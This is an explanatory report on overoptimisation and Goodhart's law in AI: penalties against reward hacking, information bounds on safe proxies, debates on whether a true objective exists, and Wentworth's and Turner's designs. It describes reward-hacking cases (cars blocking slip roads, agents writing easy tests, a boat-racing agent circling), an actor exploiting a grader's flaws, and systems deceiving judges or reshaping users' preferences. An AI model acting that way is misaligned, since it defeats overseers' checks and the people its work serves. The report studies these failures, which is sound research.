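When an agent makes many decisions, what the penalty compares also matters. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin was close to the reference policy by that measure, but over time it pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They can't get this divergence directly from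 the simulator, so they train a second network to estimate it.

They tested the penalties in five settings, including the traffic and insulin simulations. In the chatbot setting, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
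|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the chatbot, the two kinds of comparison are the same, so only the divergence changes.)

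Without a penalty, the agents did much worse than the reference policy in every setting. In the traffic simulation, for instance, automated cars blocked the slip roads, which let motorway traffic speed up. The chi-squared penalty prevented this drop in performance in every setting. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin settings, but only about 11% in the pandemic setting. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs.

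But these results use the best penalty strength for each method, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to find it. The theory suggests a strength that depends on r, which a designer has to estimate. People could estimate r by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is easier than judging every strange thing an optimiser might do. With estimates of r and χ², a designer can also calculate the right-hand side of the bound during training. If it is above zero, the true reward has improved.

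### Limiting the planning horizon

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on how strongly an agent optimises restricts everything the agent does, good or bad, and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. It favours limiting how far ahead the agent learns to plan.

Suppose a coding agent first writes the tests for a program and then the program. If the final result determines the reward for both steps, the agent can learn to write easy tests. Alternatively, an overseer can reward the tests for how useful they look when they are written, and training never adjusts that step in response to what happens later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which this kind of training prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks, including one in a task where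 the agent works from tests.

The agent can still optimise hard within each step, so this approach sacrifices less performance than a general limit on optimisation. But the agent can also exploit a flaw that increases its reward within a single step. The overseer must recognise a good step without seeing its results, so the agent won't learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

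### How much information would a safe proxy need?

None of these limits would be necessary if people could write a proxy that was safe to maximise. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount of information that such a proxy must contain. In their model, an agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. Write r* for the true reward function, r̂ for the proxy, and I(r*; r̂) for the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer has to supply at least that many bits. If the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, then

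I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ).

Here V̄ is the average true reward from maximising the best objective that somebody could choose without any information, and σ̄ is its standard deviation. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages.

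A simple case adapted from the paper's shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups. Only one group will be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent finds out, then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the designer must put a safe outcome at the top of every group, or at least most of them. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits, and making the top outcome safe half the time takes about 4. Since the groups are unrelated, the designer needs at least 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bits.

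That is only 500 bytes. A billion groups would take half a gigabyte, which is still manageable. Marklund and colleagues get an impractical total from the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome, meaning a record of everything the agent observes, might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some were not achievable.

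This step is weaker than the theorem. The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how many bits it takes to describe one. If a record contains a trillion bits but is safe whenever 1,000 particular bits are right, identifying a safe record takes only about 1,000 bits. The requirement is astronomical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

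### Do rewards have to be independent?

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who likes a town with a working hospital will also like the same town with one more lamp post.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, but rewards are independent between clusters. The same bound then holds, with p now the chance of achieving any outcome in a cluster. A cluster is easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound may be much lower.

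They argue that it would stay high, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable together or not at all. The bound depends heavily on whether this is true. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and each is achievable in one environment in 1,000. 1/p stays at 1,000 if they are all achievable in the same environments, but falls to 1.6 if their chances are independent, because the cluster is then achievable 63% of the time.

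The clusters also leave out general rules. "Nobody should die" applies to very different outcomes, from a power cut to a war. If 1,000 yes-or-no answers determined everything a person wanted, then 1,000 bits would specify the true reward exactly, however many outcomes there were. A learned reward model has to learn such rules from its data, and it may get them wrong for outcomes unlike any it has seen. The theorem shows how much information it takes to specify values without general rules, but not how well AI systems will learn those rules. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

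### Goldilocks' law

Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward. Optimising with pressure λ multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that, however tight the limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a higher average true reward than at the start, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

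When λ is close to zero, increasing it changes the true reward at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward among the starting policies. If that covariance is positive, a small amount of optimisation increases the true reward.

Suppose 10% of the starting policies are helpful, with a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. A few are disastrous, with a true value of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. The rest have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. This is the average true value at different levels of pressure:

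| λ | 1 policy in 1,000 is disastrous | 1 in 10,000 is disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Some pressure beats both no pressure and extreme pressure, but the best amount depends on how common the disastrous policies are. At λ = 2 the two cases look almost the same, so a designer who measured the true value only up to that point would learn little about where it peaks. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, but it doesn't give the λ that suits the proxy a designer has.

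### Is a principled limit possible?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful can't be known in advance, because nobody can measure the tail of the proxy's error distribution. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

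The first claim is right if "in advance" means from theory alone. But it undermines the proposed limit, because nobody can leave a margin before a point they can't locate. The paper does not specify how large the margin should be. Restricting the model may not work either, since in Gao and colleagues' experiments the chatbot's size made almost no difference to where overoptimisation began.

A developer can use the quantilizer's bound or the chi-squared bound to show that some amount of optimisation is safe without knowing where the breaking point is. The quantilizer's bound depends on the expected harm under the reference policy, and the chi-squared bound depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Unlike the unknown tail, both are quantities that people can try to measure in ordinary behaviour, though the resulting limit is only as reliable as the measurement.

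Developers can also look for the breaking point as they go. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule does this using only the proxy, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A more direct method is to have people judge the system at intervals, save each version, and return to an earlier one if the true value falls. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling held far beyond the data they based it on, so developers may sometimes be able to forecast the peak in true value. Checking at intervals and forecasting both assume that problems at high levels of optimisation show some sign at lower levels. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with the adversarial one last. A system that can't yet deceive its judges will pass their checks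 honestly, but those results are weak evidence about a later version that can deceive them.

A held-out check, which scores the system with tests or judges that played no part in training, helps only if its errors differ from the proxy's. It also needs many cases to detect rare harms. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 random cases without a failure. If the developer uses the check to choose among many versions, it becomes a second proxy, subject to the optimizer's curse. A final check that nobody has used to choose a version avoids this problem, but it can serve this purpose only once.

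Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, a case their bound doesn't cover because it applies to an objective that designers fix at the start. People can correct what they see, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. This feedback reduces how much people have to specify beforehand, but it has to arrive in time, people must be able to judge unfamiliar behaviour, and the agent must not influence their answers.

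The case for setting a limit on optimisation in advance is strongest where the first serious failure would be irreversible. If optimisation makes a chatbot's answers too long, its developers can notice the problem and restore an earlier version, but they can't undo a blackout or a market crash that way. Where failure is irreversible, developers have to rely on evidence about the reference policy and accept that the system will rarely do anything much better than that policy could have done by chance.

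## Does the argument assume that there is a true objective?

Every argument for restraint so far has assumed a true value V for scoring outcomes. Without a standard like this, nobody can say that a quantilizer does less harm than a maximiser, or that a chatbot's answers got worse. If people have no single true objective, it isn't clear what these claims mean.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist turned this worry into an argument, which Kaj Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, brought to the forum LessWrong. It starts from the observation that caution about proxies is easy to recommend but hard to justify to anyone who doesn't already agree. In steps:

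1. To convince a sceptic that a cautious strategy beats global optimisation (computing the best option under your own model and taking it), you have to show that its results are better.
2. That requires a standard for judging results.
3. Any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own.
4. Some sceptics will accept only a formal example, in which Alice's cautious strategy earns her more dollars than Bob's global optimum earns him.
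5. But anyone who offers that example has conceded that there is some function whose global optimum is the one true target.

The sceptic can then agree that Bob used a bad function or a bad model, and conclude that he should have maximised the right one.

In the earlier fertiliser example, Alice adds ten more units each year until the crop stops improving. She settles on 50 units and gains 25. Bob assumes that gains rise in a straight line with fertiliser, so he uses 100 units and gains nothing. Alice roughly follows nostalgebraist's advice to "chill out" and not jump to the supposed best option without trying the options in between. But a sceptic will say that Bob only needed a better curve, and an ecologist will add that the crop is a poor measure because the fertiliser runs into the river.

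Step 5 is too strong, because Alice can adopt Bob's standard for the sake of argument. He cares about the crop, and his method failed by that standard, whether or not she shares it. But she can only argue this way against someone who has a definite standard.

### A goal that nobody can write down

Some readers thought the argument had missed a simpler possibility, that a true goal exists but is hard to measure or understand. Brendan Long, commenting on Kaj Sotala's post, said that Goodhart's law is about the difficulty of specifying a measurable target that matches your goal, not about whether the goal exists. Suppose he wants fewer people to catch COVID-19, by means he approves of, and donates to a charity that aims to reduce the official case numbers. The charity could spend his money bribing people not to report their illness. His goal was well defined, but he couldn't measure it. Another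 commenter, Dagon, also accepted that a true goal exists but saw no reason to think anyone could understand it. It might have billions of terms, and people can't fully discover even their own part of it by introspection.

Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably a proxy too, perhaps for fewer deaths, and that following the chain of proxies far enough is likely to lead to something that isn't well defined. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thought this was the point of the word "recursive". He argued that when people contrast a "true goal" with a "proxy", they have probably written down two proxies of different quality. They can keep writing better proxies or try to manage without a written function.

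Long's reply is good enough for the theorems in this report, since none of their proofs requires anybody to know V. A chain of proxies isn't necessarily a problem either. Suppose people keep revising a measure, and the first revision changes the score of any option by at most 1, the next by at most ½, the next by at most ¼, and so on. All the revisions together change a score by at most 2. The scores therefore approach a limit, and by the 2ε bound, maximising the first measure loses at most 4 by the standard of that limit, which nobody has to write down. If the revisions stay large, there may be no limit. So it matters whether people's corrections to their measures get smaller, and nobody knows whether they do for unfamiliar options.

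### When the goal is incoherent

David Manheim objected that a goal with billions of terms is complicated but still coherent. He doubts that individuals are coherent and is certain that groups aren't. His example is a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. The child will throw a tantrum whatever they buy, and no metric for choosing sweets would prevent it. In Manheim's view this isn't really a Goodhart failure, because the child hasn't settled what to want.

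In his paper on metrics, Manheim observes that Goodhart and Campbell implicitly assumed a coherent goal that people understand. Education often has no such goal. People want it to produce satisfied adults, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. These aims can conflict, their results take decades to observe, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss them.

Three school governors who must choose between a laboratory, a library and a sports hall can show how a group becomes incoherent even if each member is clear:

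| Governor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratory | Library | Hall |
| B | Library | Hall | Laboratory |
| C | Hall | Laboratory | Library |

A majority prefers the laboratory to the library, the library to the hall, and the hall to the laboratory, so whatever the governors build, two of the three would have preferred something else. No score can reproduce these preferences, because the laboratory would have to score higher than itself. Manheim cites Arrow's theorem, a more general result that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

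A better proxy can't fix this. Manheim recommends structured discussion, followed by a compromise that everyone finds acceptable even if nobody finds it optimal. He thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric.

It is hard to tell complicated values from incoherent ones, though. Dagon pointed out that any single decision can be described as optimising something. Manheim replied that a description flexible enough to fit anything is no use for prediction. Demski agreed with Dagon that behaviour alone can't show whether someone's values are coherent, since any sequence of actions can be justified by some set of values. But he noted that we know more about people than their behaviour. For instance, we know that most people like food and are not always sensible about getting it. People seem to have partly coherent values, so only some of their disappointments are Goodhart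 failures.

### Preferences without a utility function

Demski also rejected the assumption that a rational agent needs a function to maximise. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, attacks a view he calls reductive utility, which makes three claims:

- An agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, called worlds.
- Its preferences come from a utility function that gives every world a number.
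- A computer program could calculate that number, to any accuracy, from a description of the world.

The third claim excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose you get 10 if you ever push a button and −10 if you never do. We can describe a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day you push the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that has read a million zeros can't return −10, because the next digit might be a 1, and it can't return 10, because the remaining digits might all be 0. In the world where you never push the button, it reads zeros forever and never gives an answer.

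Demski's alternative uses a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents value events instead of worlds. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "it rains on the school trip". If A and B can't both happen, their values must satisfy

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a dry trip is worth 10 and has probability 0.6, while a wet trip is worth 0 and has probability 0.4. The trip as a whole is then worth 6. A teacher could divide "wet" into drizzle (probability 0.3, worth 2) and downpour (probability 0.1, worth −6), and the average for "wet" would still be 0. She can keep adding detail without ever reaching a complete description of the world. This framework only requires an event's value to equal the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, whereas on the reductive view it is calculated from the worlds the event contains.

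The button is now manageable. Say you give a probability of ½ to never pushing it, ¼ to pushing it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Your prospects are worth 0. If the first day passes without a push, the chance that you never will rises to ⅔ and the value falls to −3.3. After the second day it is −6. You can do this arithmetic even though no program can compute the utility of every world. (An agent with these beliefs would of course push the button at once.)

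Demski goes further by drawing on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to statements it can't yet prove. The agent may revise its expectations of value however it likes, provided nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. It then has no fixed function, only estimates that change as it thinks. Such an agent might still put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it soon, which Demski considers an unsolved alignment problem.

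A reviewer commenting below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* finds the case for the new framework weak. The reviewer agrees that preferences should be about things like human welfare, not quantum fields, but argues that other theories achieve this and keep a utility function. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and notes that expectations can be uncomputable too. For example, if you pick a random computer program and push the button on the day the program halts, no procedure can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the chance that you will ever push the button.

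These objections are serious for a theory of rational agents, but less so for the reply to nostalgebraist. Alice can value the event "I harvest 25" above the event "I harvest nothing" without ranking every possible world, so she hasn't conceded step 5. A sceptic could answer that the numbers she now gives to events are her true target. But if she expects to revise them after more thought, she has no reason to treat them as final.

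In the discussion under Kaj Sotala's post, Demski draws a practical lesson from this. It is fine to write a function that roughly represents your preferences, but holding on to it after your preferences have changed creates a risk much like Goodhart's. Suppose a town council scores plans by giving parking three times the weight of trees, which is exactly what residents want. Ten years later they want the reverse:

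| Plan | Parking | Trees | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 90 | 10 | 280 | 120 |
| Square | 50 | 60 | 210 | 230 |

Software that still uses the old weights will build the car park, even though the function was correct when the council wrote it. Following current preferences is also risky, because an optimiser can raise its score by changing what people want, as in the simulated recommender whose suggestions changed its user's taste.

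Coherence alone gives little protection either. Neth considers the proposal that an agent should simply obey the axioms of decision theory, such as preferring a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c. Theorems then guarantee that its choices maximise some utility function, without anyone having to write one down. But an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. Having it also learn what people prefer is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions knowing someone's preferences is equivalent to knowing their utility function.

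### How much of the utility function do the proofs use?

Neth begins with a single true utility function and then checks how much of it his results need. A temperature in Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying and adding, and decision theorists usually treat utility in the same way. If u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. This is a positive affine transformation. Each of the conditions for proxy failure described earlier survives a different range of changes to u:

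| Condition | Changes to u that it survives | What people must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Positive affine transformations | Utility, apart from its zero and its unit |
| Actual Balance | Any change that keeps the order of states | Which states are better than which |
| Minimal Balance | Any change that keeps the best states best | Which states are best |

The transformation preserves compactness because au + b is at least v exactly when u is at least (v − b)/a, so the sets that have to be compact stay the same and only their thresholds change. For Actual Balance, the ranking may leave some pairs of states unranked. Minimal Balance doesn't need a ranking of the states below the top.

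This weakens step 5 considerably. Neth's proofs use a function, but the conclusion that the optimiser ends up below its starting point depends only on comparisons. His measures of the size of the loss require more than comparisons. To decide whether measuring beauty is worth the cost, people have to put the cost and the loss on the same scale.

### Agreement without a single ranking

Suppose people disagree, or one person is undecided, about how much happiness matters compared with beauty. In Neth's example the world starts at 3 units of each, and the optimiser raises happiness until no beauty is left. This is how the route looks if a unit of happiness is worth one, two or three units of beauty:

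| Worth of happiness | Start | Highest point | Happiness at highest point | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.58 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 10.21 | 3.74 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 14.04 | 3.91 | 12.74 |

The three rankings have different best stopping points, and the last one places the end above the start. But all three place the end below a stop at 3.7 units of happiness, where the totals are 6.51, 10.21 and 13.91. Continuing to the end is therefore overoptimisation on all three rankings, even if none of them is the true one. The end would be the best point on the route only for someone who thought happiness at least 19 times as important as beauty.

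People can agree that a proxy failed even when their reasons differ. Suppose one resident thinks any town without trees is worse than today's, and another thinks the same about any town without quiet. If the proxy omits both trees and quiet, and the optimiser reduces both to their minimum, each resident will rank the result below today's town. Similarly, if a proxy that rewarded low running costs led the school to close, the three governors would all rank that below any of the three buildings.

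Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* reinterprets Goodhart's law without assuming a true objective. He argues that people have no True Values, only the values inferred by different ways of modelling them, and that the arguments about proxies show how these inferred values differ. On easy problems, this version gives the same answer as the ordinary one. For example, when OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, the agent drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race, which is a failure under any sensible model of the programmers. On hard problems, the models give different answers, and Steiner considers it bad behaviour for an AI to interpret people, or resolve these differences, in a way they would disapprove of. He accepts that this is circular, because working out what they would disapprove of also requires a model of them.

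Somebody still has to decide which rankings are acceptable, and nostalgebraist's third step applies to that decision too. A dose that poisons the river may be acceptable on every ranking if they all leave the river out. If every conceivable ranking counts, no outcome is worse than another on all of them. But Alice needs much less than a true objective to make her case. Her dose produces more crop from less fertiliser than Bob's, so she only has to rule out rankings on which a smaller crop or more fertiliser is better for its own sake. She can't show in the same way that 50 units is the best dose, because 40 units would give a crop gain of 24 instead of 25 and put less fertiliser in the river.

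## Should an AI system be designed to maximise a stated objective?

Alice could defend her dose of fertiliser without writing down a true objective, but people who build an AI system still have to decide what it should aim for. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, wants definitions that keep working however hard a system optimises for them. Alex Turner, who argued that reward need not become an agent's goal, thinks nobody will find such a definition for rating plans, so he wants designers to stop building agents that need one.

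### Definitions that survive optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth starts from a deliberately naive scheme, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to pursue the good ones. People will label some bad outcomes as good, and the AI may learn a goal that fits the labels only in situations like those in training. Neither fault is obvious at first, but an AI that optimises hard for what looks good might build a world that is beautiful on the surface and perhaps has no living people in it.

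Many people conclude that every measure breaks down under enough pressure. Wentworth's counterexample comes from security. Engineers build a device that gives off a faint radio signal, and they make sure that this signal has zero correlation with the secret signals inside. A clever adversary recovers secrets anyway from more complicated statistical patterns, because zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. The engineers should have aimed for zero mutual information. For a secret X and a leak Y, this is

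I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is the KL divergence between how often the pairs really occur and how often they would occur if X and Y were independent.

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked value Y is the square of X. The correlation between X and Y is zero, because when Y is 1, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1. But Y carries 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X, and an adversary who learns Y can guess X correctly two thirds of the time instead of one third. If the mutual information were zero, learning Y would leave the probabilities for X unchanged, and no amount of computing power would help the adversary use Y to guess X.

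Wentworth calls a definition like this a True Name, meaning a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under strong optimisation. He wants True Names for human values, or for a "pointer" from which a system could work out those values. He also wants them for more basic concepts such as goals, optimisation and abstraction.

When a reader asked why anyone should study abstraction if the aim is to define human values, Wentworth answered with an example from physics. Somebody trying to define force in 1665 would also have needed a definition of acceleration, and one of the main reasons to trust today's definition is that force reliably equals mass times acceleration. Similarly, his test for a True Name is whether researchers can show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

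*Agent foundations*, a more recent defence of this kind of research, compares it to computer science. Computation doesn't depend on what a machine is made of, and researchers found a definition of it that captured what they wanted to engineer. This precedent is encouraging only up to a point, because the theory of computation describes what a program can do and doesn't address whether its user will be glad of the result.

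### Garrabrant's correction

Wentworth first described a True Name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four variants of Goodhart's law, objected that precision is not the important feature and can even be the opposite of generality. He thought robustness to optimisation was much closer, but saw it as a consequence of having a True Name, not a definition of one. Similarly, a heavy object resists a push, but that is not a definition of inertia. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness doesn't define a True Name, though he thought it might be a sufficient condition.

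This affects how researchers should look for True Names. Testing a definition under optimisation pressure can show that it is bad, but doesn't suggest a better one. Resistance to manipulation isn't enough, because a measure can be impossible to manipulate and still be unrelated to the goal. For example, a nail factory can't manipulate a bonus that depends on the day of the week, but that bonus won't lead to better nails.

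### Does the security example work?

A commenter, TLW, objected that real devices never have exactly zero mutual information, and that a finite sample could not confirm it if they did. For example, if two independent coins both land heads, heads, tails, the sample alone suggests that they are connected.

Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, which is the 2ε bound. The same holds for leaks. If the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms, is I, hearing the leak raises an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by at most √(I/2). With I = 0.0002, that is one percentage point. (Small leaks can still add up if the adversary collects thousands of readings of the same secret.)

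Wentworth compared the problem of checking to infinite loops. No method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but programmers can still write programs that do. TLW answered that programmers can read their code, whereas nobody has a complete description of a physical device. This seems right, and it limits what a True Name can do. A proof covers only the device the engineers have described, so a model gap can remain.

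Another commenter found a gap in the example. Suppose the secret is a random bit, the device's electricity use is another random bit, and the radio signal is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use has any mutual information with the secret on its own, but an adversary who measures both knows the secret exactly. The engineers applied a sound definition to the radio signal alone when they should have applied it to everything the adversary can observe. Formal proof checking has the same weakness, because the checker can't verify that the statement is the one people meant.

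### Are True Names necessary?

Wentworth grants that people sometimes solve such problems without a theory. In his version of the Soviet nail story, the planners switched to paying by weight and got lumps of steel, whereas competitive markets and sellers' reputations produced good nails long before economists could describe either mathematically. But people also got markets and codes badly wrong along the way, and he worries that an early mistake with powerful AI would look fine until it was too late to correct.

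Charlie Steiner doubted that markets were a good precedent, because a clever enough factory owner could get round them. Wentworth replied that economic theory identifies the conditions under which markets fail, so people know when not to trust them.

One reader suggested replacing the choice between luck and True Names with a scale based on how quickly an AI's pressure against human correction grows with its abilities. If there is almost no such pressure, ordinary training will be enough. If it is moderate, better supervision may work. Developers need True Names, definitions that hold up under any amount of optimisation, only if the pressure is extreme. Wentworth's argument shows why True Names would be valuable, but doesn't establish where real systems lie on this scale.

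### An agent that hunts for mistakes

Turner set out his case in two essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. He considers designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, rates them. Suppose designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the actor's only objective is a high rating. Any plan that the grader mistakenly gives an enormous rating then meets that objective. A more capable actor will find more of these plans.

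He illustrates this with a hypothetical mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. "Evaluation-child" cares only about plans that she would rate highly for hard work and good behaviour. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first both children do well. Then evaluation-child gets cleverer and learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans a little higher if they involve being near the teacher. So evaluation-child works a little less and spends more time at the gym. Eventually he studies his mental model of her closely enough to find a flaw. The model usually rates plans 8 or 9, but it returns 10 million if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at a particular angle. He judges plans only by this rating, so he considers this the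 best plan he has ever found.

Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, or to use it if he came across it, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. He may still misjudge which plans involve hard work, but he isn't trying to.

Turner objects to an agent whose final goal is the rating. He isn't worried here about an agent that breaks into the grader and changes its output. Evaluation-child leaves his mother alone and exploits only his own model of her. Turner also doesn't object to using grades in training, since a teacher's marks can help to produce a child who likes hard work.

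Turner thinks a True Name wouldn't help with such a design. An AI that wants you to judge that it has picked five flowers can get that judgement through plans that have nothing to do with flowers, however precisely you define a flower. He takes it as a warning sign that the problem is no easier for simple goals. A grader for moving one strawberry seems as easy to fool as a grader for human happiness, because the actor can search the same vast space of plans for either.

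This argument would not apply to an exact grader, which Turner accepts could exist in principle. A grader that gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to everything else would also be safe, but it would be useless for finding new plans. Turner's subjective confidence that nobody will train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence is about 95%, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

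### Can an agent's own values be exploited?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the essays with Turner and Charles Foster. He agreed that an agent may trick its grader, but asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. A useful AI has to choose plans that are far better than random ones, so something must select strongly for good plans. If the agent's own values do the selecting, they can also be slightly wrong.

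Shah's example is "almost-value-child", who learned to value challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Likewise, a trainer who wants an AI to value diamonds may be fooled once by a picture of diamonds, reward the AI for it, and so teach it to value pictures. To instil the right value, the trainer has to judge the AI's behaviour accurately, as a good grader must. Shah therefore thinks the two designs face the same underlying problem.

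Foster replied that the designs don't need equally good judgement. Designers can make an actor that cares only about ratings safe if they instil that motive and also build a grader the actor can't fool. With direct values, they need only instil the right ones. Turner added that those values don't have to be perfect. For example, a man might be kind except at one holiday home, where he becomes violent. If he knows this, he can stay away from that house and try to change. But a single overrated plan can ruin an agent that searches every plan for the highest rating. Shah accepted that training an actor to have direct values might need only a fairly good evaluator, while the ratings design might need an almost perfect one, but he was not convinced that direct values were more promising overall.

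He also argued that optimisation can distort an agent's own concepts. Suppose an AI really values diamonds and runs huge factories, and it finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot at that scale, so the AI has an incentive to consider how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Over many such decisions, it might drift towards making stones that nobody else would call diamonds.

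Foster answered that such an agent can notice the danger. Because it wants diamonds, it also wants to keep its idea of a diamond from drifting, and it might refuse to lower its standard until it can prevent further reductions. That depends on the agent recognising the drift, which seems more likely for impurities than for a flaw it has never thought about.

Turner concedes that agents with direct values can still fool themselves. In an example from another commenter, value-child reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and the operation kills him. Parts of one mind can also mislead each other. A person who wants a golden laptop may focus on how buying it will help the economy, so that her wish to help others also favours the purchase. Turner expects such errors to be rarer when the agent isn't searching for them, and he thinks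 smart agents would want to avoid them.

### Aiming at the outcome or at the estimate

The designs can look almost identical in code. Turner sketched an agent that values diamonds. It considers changes to its plan, predicts their consequences and prefers the changes that lead to more diamonds. Shah asked why this agent wasn't simply maximising the output of a grader.

Foster states the distinction most clearly. Let M(p) be the outcome that an agent's model predicts for plan p, and let S score outcomes by the number of diamonds. One agent aims to make S(M(p)) high. The other aims to make S high for the actual outcome, and treats S(M(p)) as evidence about that. If the model overestimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the error helps the first agent meet its goal, while the second agent aims to correct the model.

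Suppose plan A will certainly produce 100 diamonds. The model predicts 1,000 for plan B, but 95% of plans with such extreme predictions rest on a modelling error and produce none. An agent that maximises the predicted number chooses B, but one that accounts for these errors expects only 50 diamonds from B, so it chooses A or investigates B before deciding.

The second agent applies the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, which requires knowing how often its predictions fail. Turner agrees with Arbital that a wide enough search will also find flaws in that knowledge, and he concludes that the agent shouldn't search so widely. For example, if he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may choose the wrong one, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal.

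An agent can also defend its grader. Shah imagines a grader that sees the actor's reasoning and its finished plan, rejects any plan to look for errors in the grader, and does not let the actor become much more capable unless the grader improves too. Turner doubts this would last. He argues that the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than inventing one fails when someone designed the plan to deceive the checker.

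### Does good planning require a global search?

The main disagreement is about where good plans come from. In the textbook picture, an agent considers every possible plan and takes the one with the highest evaluation. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and the agent has to avoid badly overrating any of them. Turner thinks a sensible agent would never attempt this. It would decide what to think about next, ignore most possibilities and choose among a few plans that its experience suggests.

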